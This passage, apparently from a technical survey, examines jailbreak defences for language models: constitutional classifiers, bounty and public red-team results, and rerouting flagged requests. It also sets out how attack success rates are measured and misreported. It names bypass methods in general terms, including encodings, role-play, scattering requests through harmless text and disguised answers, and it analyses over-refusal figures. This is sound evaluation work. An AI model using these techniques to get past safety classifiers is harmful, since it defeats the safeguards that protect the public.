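The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The team turns the rules into data as follows:

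1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The team translates and rewords these examples, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The team adds harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifiers don't learn to flag everything about chemistry.

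If a new danger appears, the team can add a rule and generate fresh examples instead of collecting them by hand.

The output classifier learns to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete one will be harmful. Its training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_k)$$

Here *p_k* is the classifier's estimate, after *k* of the *T* tokens, of the probability that the complete text is harmful. The label *y* is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not, and *ℓ* grows as the estimate moves away from the label. *L*_text is the ordinary next-token prediction error, and *λ* sets its weight. StreamGuard has a similar aim but learns from several possible continuations of each answer instead of one.

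### The prototype and the usable version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six.

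However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A gate that refuses that much should stop many attacks, so the result is weak evidence about any system people would want to use.

In many of the better reports, testers exploited the grading instead of the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was close to harmless, and others got the model to write at such length that it happened to cover enough of the expected points. A software fault also let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the fault.

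The team also ran a sample of the testers' prompts through parts of the system. With Claude's ordinary safety training alone, about 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. This is fairly direct evidence that a decision before the answer can stop most attacks, though the prototype also had a very high refusal rate. The 14% starting rate was also low, probably because the testers had watered down their questions to get past the classifiers.

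Sharma and colleagues then built a system that needed less computation, with smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86% against Claude alone and 4.4% against the guarded version. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. They also increased computation by 23.7%.

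The failed attacks and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the low refusal rate was measured on the later system, which had faced only automated tests by then. The low rate also depends on the later system's narrow subject. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the resulting gate wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

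### A week of public attacks

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The successful methods included familiar attacks such as encodings, role-play and replacing alarming words with innocent ones.

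Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers. Both points are fair, but a government weapons programme could spend far more than the test's 3,700 hours.

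The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, writing that a method that gets answers to only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that amateurs need detailed, reliable answers at nearly every step of a long process. In a simplified version of their calculation, an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step would get detailed answers to all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker needs help with all of them. Willison's objection holds for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step and needs only one answer.

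### A cheaper successor

Attackers then found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier misses it. Other attacks get the model to disguise its answer, which the output classifier cannot decode because it never receives the prompt.

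These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of hard science questions, but 49% and 32.3% under two of them. The difference between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce capability even less.

The team's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which first checks the prompt alone and then checks the answer together with the prompt, so it works as both a gate and a streaming monitor. Because it takes 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, the team put a lighter classifier in front of it. This lighter classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. It never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms waste some compute but don't affect users.

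In the final system, a probe on the model's activations does this first screening and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do, which is why the combination helps.

The table compares the four systems tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

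| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

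The later system uses far less compute than the oldest one, but it is much less certain that it is more robust. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the testers found one. If the two systems were equally robust and the attempts independent, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The prizes and questions also changed between tests.

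No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. This is encouraging, but it may only mean that the people who could find one weren't testing it. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the system with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also claims that a probe is harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The suffixes that Derya and Sunar fitted to JBShield did manipulate such representations, though on a much smaller model and against a different detector.

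### What real traffic can show

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system flagged one request in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on all traffic, including any real attacks, although Anthropic describes it as a rate on harmless queries. The 87% drop that Anthropic reports from the original classifiers is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

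Figures like these are better evidence than any benchmark of what a gate costs and how often ordinary users run into it, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed. A low refusal rate doesn't show that a gate catches attacks, since a gate that never refused anything would have a rate of zero. Companies do look for missed attacks afterwards. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic, and OpenAI lists "offline detection" among its safeguards, but the figures still omit any attack that gets past those checks too.

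An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide the fact that a gate refuses a small group of users often. Most users never ask about toxins, so a gate could refuse half of all toxicologists' questions and barely change the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more false positives on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

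### Sending a flagged request to another model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, usually switches a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright. SC Media, citing the system card, reports that the cybersecurity safeguard first screens the model's activations and then has a classifier make the final decision. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, lists Opus 5 as the replacement for biology and chemistry requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user gets a notice and can turn off the switching. Developers who build on Claude have to set up the switching themselves.

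With rerouting, a false alarm matters much less because an honest user still gets an answer, usually a good one. The operator can then set a lower threshold and miss fewer attacks. Rerouting works only if the weaker model can't cause the harm in question, and it does little for people who need the stronger one. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. An attacker could presumably plant alarming text in a document to switch a company's agent to a weaker model. Switching models is still better than stopping the task, which is what the detectors in AgentDojo did.

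In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company expected complaints about over-refusal and accepted them. At launch, almost all biology questions went to a weaker model.

Anthropic later rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. If the new classifier still catches the harmful requests, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary by Anthropic's revised standard. Before the change, people asking about their lab results had been getting a weaker model for two months. Research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers a switch.

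OpenAI has made a similar tradeoff. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### One bypass and a suspended model

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

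Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still decided to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it has the same limits as a test with stored suffixes.

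Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It scores how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The scale is more informative than a success rate alone, but the rating depends a lot on who does the scoring. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the evidence did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems.

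### The objection to a yes-or-no decision

Someone who asks how burglars get past a common type of window lock may be a burglar or a worried tenant, and a gate whose only input is the question can't distinguish the two. A useful reply could explain that the lock is weak and recommend a better one without describing how to open it, but a gate that can only allow or refuse the request can't select that reply.

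OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) argues for "safe completions". OpenAI trains the model to be as helpful as it can within a safety policy for the answer, rather than to classify the user's request as acceptable or not. The company argues that refusal training is brittle when users hide their intent, and that it suits biology and cybersecurity especially badly, because a general answer in those fields may be safe when a detailed one isn't.

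OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and reported that the new model was safer, particularly on dual-use prompts, had less severe remaining failures, and was substantially more helpful. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments that could isolate it, but describes both sets of results in the card only in words.

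In the card's tests of known jailbreaks on prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe answers 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for o3. GPT-5's faster model scored 93.4%, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o. These differences are small, so safe completions don't seem to have made the models much more or less resistant to familiar attacks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses needlessly less often.

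### The case for refusing outright

Safe completions require a model under attack to make a difficult judgement about how much detail to give. An attacker can push for a little more each time or combine several partial answers. If one detailed answer could contribute to a biological weapon, it may be reasonable to accept wrongly refusing some honest questions. This argument is strongest for a few severe categories and is a poor reason to refuse lower-risk questions, such as those about window locks.

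Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests partly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
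| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow, apart from false alarms |

An operator can combine a hard gate for the top of such a list with safe completions for the rest. OpenAI already uses several layers of cyber safeguards, including trained refusals and separate classifiers. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations.

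### Judging cyber requests by their content

A gate also needs a rule for what counts as a dangerous request. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the security company Irregular, argues that the rule should ignore users' stated purpose. Irregular gave three leading models two prompts that asked for identical actions, and all three refused one and complied with the other because the stated purpose differed. Anyone can claim to be a defender, so a gate that relies on such claims mostly stops honest people who don't think to explain their purpose.

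Irregular proposes rating the technical content of each request as low, moderate or high on five points:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm could follow if the user meant harm
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

The two prompts asked the model to search for login credentials and delete the logs. Irregular's experts rated the potential harm moderate and the benefit to defenders limited. A strict policy that allows only low-risk requests with at least moderate benefit would refuse both prompts, whatever the user claimed. Irregular warns that such a policy would also block a lot of useful defensive work. An operator could apply a looser policy to the same ratings.

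The proposal is still a way of organising expert judgement. People assigned the ratings by hand, and a working gate would need a classifier to assign them. The proposal also covers only one prompt at a time, so a gate built on it could miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. The UK AI Security Institute funded part of the work.

Anthropic holds that context separates a legitimate break-in test from a crime, meaning who is doing the work and with what authority. An operator can check this outside the conversation, so Anthropic's view need not conflict with Irregular's. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give security and life-science professionals access to models with looser safeguards. OpenAI has blocked exploit creation in the public version of Astra and plans to open more advanced work to trusted users through its Daybreak programme, according to Android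 Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Verification lets the gate stay strict for unverified users, though a verified user can still misuse the access or lose control of the account.

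## What a reported fall in attack success means

When researchers report that a module cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 90%, the figure depends on how well the module detects attacks, what the model does with the attacks that get through, how the researchers averaged and counted, and who or what judged the answers. Much of this is arithmetic that a reader can redo.

### What happens to the attacks a gate misses

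An attack on a model with a gate can succeed in two ways. Either the gate misses it and the model complies, or the gate flags it and a harmful answer comes out anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{miss})\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{miss}) + P(\text{flag})\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{flag})$$

If the gate returns a fixed refusal, a flagged attack can't succeed, so the second product is zero and only the first remains. The second product matters when the gate only pushes the model towards refusal, because a flagged attack can still succeed. This is probably how most of the role-play attacks beat Bosco and Srinivasan's gate.

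Suppose 57% of attacks succeed against a model without a gate, the rate that Wu and Lin report for suffixes, and a gate with a fixed refusal catches 90% of them. If the missed attacks also succeed 57% of the time, the ASR falls to 0.10 × 0.57, or 5.7%. That is a relative reduction of 90%, the same as the share of attacks caught. If the missed attacks succeed 95% of the time, the ASR is 9.5% and the reduction is 83%. The ASR can range from zero, if all the missed attacks fail, to 10%, if they all succeed.

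Attacks that the gate misses may succeed unusually often because the gate and the model can fail for the same reason. For example, both may treat a harmful request as harmless when it is reworded as an academic question. A gate that reads the model's own activations seems especially vulnerable, since Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording could make a model internally represent a harmful request as harmless.

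A disguise can also get past the gate but leave the model unable to help. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreaks that get around safety training tend to make a model less capable. When they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent. A guard model that can't read Scots Gaelic might miss all these requests without causing much harm.

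A paper should therefore report both the final ASR and the share of attacks that the gate missed. With only the final ASR, readers can't tell how much of the protection came from the model. In the example above, an operator who moved the same gate to a more compliant model could see the ASR rise from 5.7% to almost 10%.

### Averaging over attacks

Suppose a module lowers the success rate of one attack from 90% to 1%, and of another from 10% to 8%. The average success rate falls from 50% to 4.5%, a relative reduction of 91%. But the relative reductions for the two attacks are 98.9% and 20%, which average 59%. Pooling the prompts gives a third figure, which depends on the number of prompts for each attack. With 100 prompts for the first attack and 2,000 for the second, the reduction is 44%.

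All three calculations are correct. The 91% figure gives most weight to the attack that worked best before, which is reasonable if attackers would have chosen that one. But attackers can switch, and against this module they would use the second attack, which still works 8% of the time. An average doesn't show this, so a separate result for each attack is more useful. The fine-tuning method of Xie and colleagues has a headline figure of "approximately 95%", but one attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on one model.

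The average ASR also depends on which cases researchers include. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models. With keyword matching as the judge, the average ASR was 68.3%. Including plain requests, with no attack, lowered it to 62.1%.

### Repeated attempts

If each of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as false alarms over several tool outputs. With *p* at 5% and *K* at 20, it is

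$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A module that looks strong in a test with one attempt per request may therefore give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

The 64% assumes that every request has the same 5% chance. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR is still 5% after 20 attempts. Real requests lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. For large *K*, the ASR is then approximately

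$$\text{ASR}_K \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small *α* means that many requests almost never succeed, so the ASR climbs slowly. With *α* at 0.2 and *β* at 3.8, the average chance per attempt is again 5%, but the ASR after 20 attempts is about 32%. For a given average, differences between requests can only lower the figure, so 64% is the most that 20 independent attempts could achieve. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

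Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one had the higher ASR after a single attempt and the other after 15. A defence's advantage over a rival in a one-attempt test could likewise disappear with more attempts.

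Some researchers measure how reliably an attack works instead of whether it ever works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. By that rule, an attack with a 95% chance of success per attempt scores 36% over 20 independent attempts. It scores almost 100% under the usual rule, which requires only one success.

A gate has one advantage over a model's own refusals when an attacker can retry. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, each 100 times, at a common sampling temperature. In their main test, with one answer per request, none had succeeded. With 100 answers, a judge that scored usefulness counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. A gate that scores the prompt always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a request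 that it flags. In the earlier example, resending could raise the ASR from 5.7% towards 10%, but the attacker would have to change the wording to get beyond that.

### How much a small test can show

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. This is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

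Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests for each attack and model, as many other researchers do. If none of the 50 succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 6%. Even at a rate of 3% for every request, an attacker would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Small tests are a particular problem when researchers compare two good modules. If one lets through none of 50 attacks and the other lets through two, the reported rates are 0% and 4%, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

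These limits are also valid only if the test prompts are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and Wu and Lin's 300,000 prompts may not be.

### The cost to honest users

On a busy service, harmful requests may be rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that really are harmful is

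$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4.5\%$$

In a million requests, the gate flags 950 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The problem usually doesn't show up in test sets because harmful prompts make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. If half the prompts in a test are harmful, the same gate's flags are correct 98% of the time. The F1 score has the same weakness because it depends partly on the share of harmful prompts. The detection rate and the false positive rate carry over to real traffic better, provided that the test prompts resemble real ones.

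The gate also prevented fewer than 950 harmful answers, because the model would have refused many of those 950 requests anyway. If the model would have answered 10% of them, the gate prevented 95 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 210 harmless requests for each answer it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the answers could do.

### How the judge changes the result

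The simplest judges search an answer for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none, so they measure only whether the model avoided those phrases. Nguyen and colleagues compared this kind of judge with two others: a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and a language model that scored how useful each answer would be to the attacker. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three models for four of the attacks.

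| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised suffixes | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks by keyword matching and worst by the usefulness score. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

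For a gate, the choice of scoring method mainly affects the size of the fall in percentage points. Suppose a gate with a fixed refusal catches 90% of the suffix attacks in the table, and the attacks it misses are typical of the set. The ASR would fall by 59 points with keyword matching and by 24 points with the usefulness score, but the relative reduction would be 90% in both cases.

Keyword matching can also make a module look better than it is, because it treats any answer containing a refusal phrase as safe. On Vicuna, persuasive rewording succeeded for 46 of 50 requests by keyword matching, but for all 50 by the usefulness score. This error is especially likely with modules that steer the model towards refusal or write its first words, since the model may apologise and then help.

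Incoherent text causes the opposite error, inflating the attack success rate (ASR). The judge in Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison counted broken text as compliance, which gave a rival method an ASR of 100%. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times and measured 100% success by keyword matching, but some of the answers they read were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

#### Scoring usefulness

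StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues introduced, tries to avoid these errors. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores 0.625, which counts as a successful attack at the 0.5 threshold used in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

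Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's scoring rules overstated it by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier. Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT themselves, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that StrongREJECT agreed well with people on two datasets.

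A judge that can't check whether a recipe works may give a high score to a convincing one that would fail, and people have the same difficulty. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

#### Where judges disagree

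Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers to suffix attacks, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. All eight agreed on 928 answers (89%), but 918 of those were answers they all judged to be failed attacks. A human annotator counted 48 answers as successful attacks, and the judges disagreed with each other on 39 of them.

The choice of judge reversed the comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The human annotator found hardly any difference, with attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. HarmBench's classifier gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, largely because it flagged Llama 3's refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point that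 may contain errors, but a refusal that mentions a bomb is clearly not a successful attack.

The ASR also depends on the threshold for success. One of the judges rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 3 or more as success gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks of this kind and found that 23 did not define harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for judges, close to chance. But people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result shows that other judges are poor at correcting that judge's mistakes, not that they are wrong about half of all answers.

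The study exposes a problem with measuring attacks that make many attempts. By its counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, although the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. One of the attacks generated up to 10,000 answers per request, and each gave the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

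The study corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. This removes false successes but can't add back harmful answers that the judge missed. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates.

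The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. To check this, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers, what the attacker can do, and how the researchers combine several attempts into one result. One earlier study failed this condition when it reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The 89% was the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded, while GCG got one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent answers 98% of the time.

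Chouldechova and colleagues suggest plain resampling as a baseline for any attack that makes many attempts. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The 5-point gap means little because the two tests used different judges, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

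The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the prompts and the judge measure what the researchers say they do. Some prompts labeled harmful aren't. One set included a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work, and researchers found that only one of its ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Such prompts especially distort tests of gates, because a gate that correctly lets them through appears to miss attacks, while a cruder gate that blocks them scores better.

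The judge's errors also have to be similar on both sides of the comparison. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected ASR is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Suppose attacks truly succeed against two systems half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first system, the measured ASR is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the second, it is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy is the same, yet one system looks much safer.

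A before-and-after test within one study avoids many of these problems, because the prompts, the judge and the number of attempts can stay the same. But a module may change the kind of text the judge reads, and therefore the errors the judge makes. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of answers produced with and without the module.

Large differences are more reliable. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, removing the refusal direction had a higher success rate than the suffix attack according to every judge, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. One working jailbreak is also enough to prove that a module can be bypassed, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that looks for such failures without measuring a rate.

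### Questions to ask of a claim

The backtranslation defence is a good test case because its designers reported more than most. The model drafts an answer, a second model infers the request from that draft, and the system refuses if the first model refuses the inferred request. The defence needs a draft, so it isn't a gate, but the same questions apply. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*.

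- **Which attacks did the researchers use, and did they fit them to the module?** On Vicuna, PAIR prompts written for the undefended model succeeded 6% of the time against backtranslation. When PAIR could query the defended system, it succeeded 44% of the time. For SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that tests several altered copies of a prompt, the figures were 24% and 98%. The suffixes were fitted only to undefended models.
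- **What is the baseline?** PAIR succeeded 92% of the time on Vicuna without a defence, so backtranslation roughly halved the success of the fitted attack, and SmoothLLM didn't reduce it at all. On GPT-3.5, stored suffixes succeeded only 6% of the time to begin with, or 3 times in 50, so a fall to zero shows very little.
- **What does the module add over detect-then-refuse?** The nearest comparison in the paper asks the model to rate its own answer and refuses if the rating is bad. On Llama 2, this simple check stopped every suffix attack, as backtranslation did. On Vicuna it let through 70% and backtranslation 2%, but Vicuna was bad at rating answers. A separate guard model would have been a tougher rival.
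- **Which judge decided, and where was the threshold?** GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. An answer with a 9 counted as a success for the defence.
- **How many attempts did the attacker get?** PAIR keeps revising its prompt in response to what the model writes, so the 44% depends on how long the search ran.
- **How often did the system refuse harmless requests?** Wang and colleagues measured the quality of answers to 80 ordinary prompts, which is a weak test of over-refusal. They acknowledge that over-refusal can happen when the second model guesses the request wrongly.
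- **Who ran the test?** The designers did, and they also set up the rival defences. They deserve credit for including an attack that exposed their own system's weakness, but an outside team with a reason to break it might have found a worse one.
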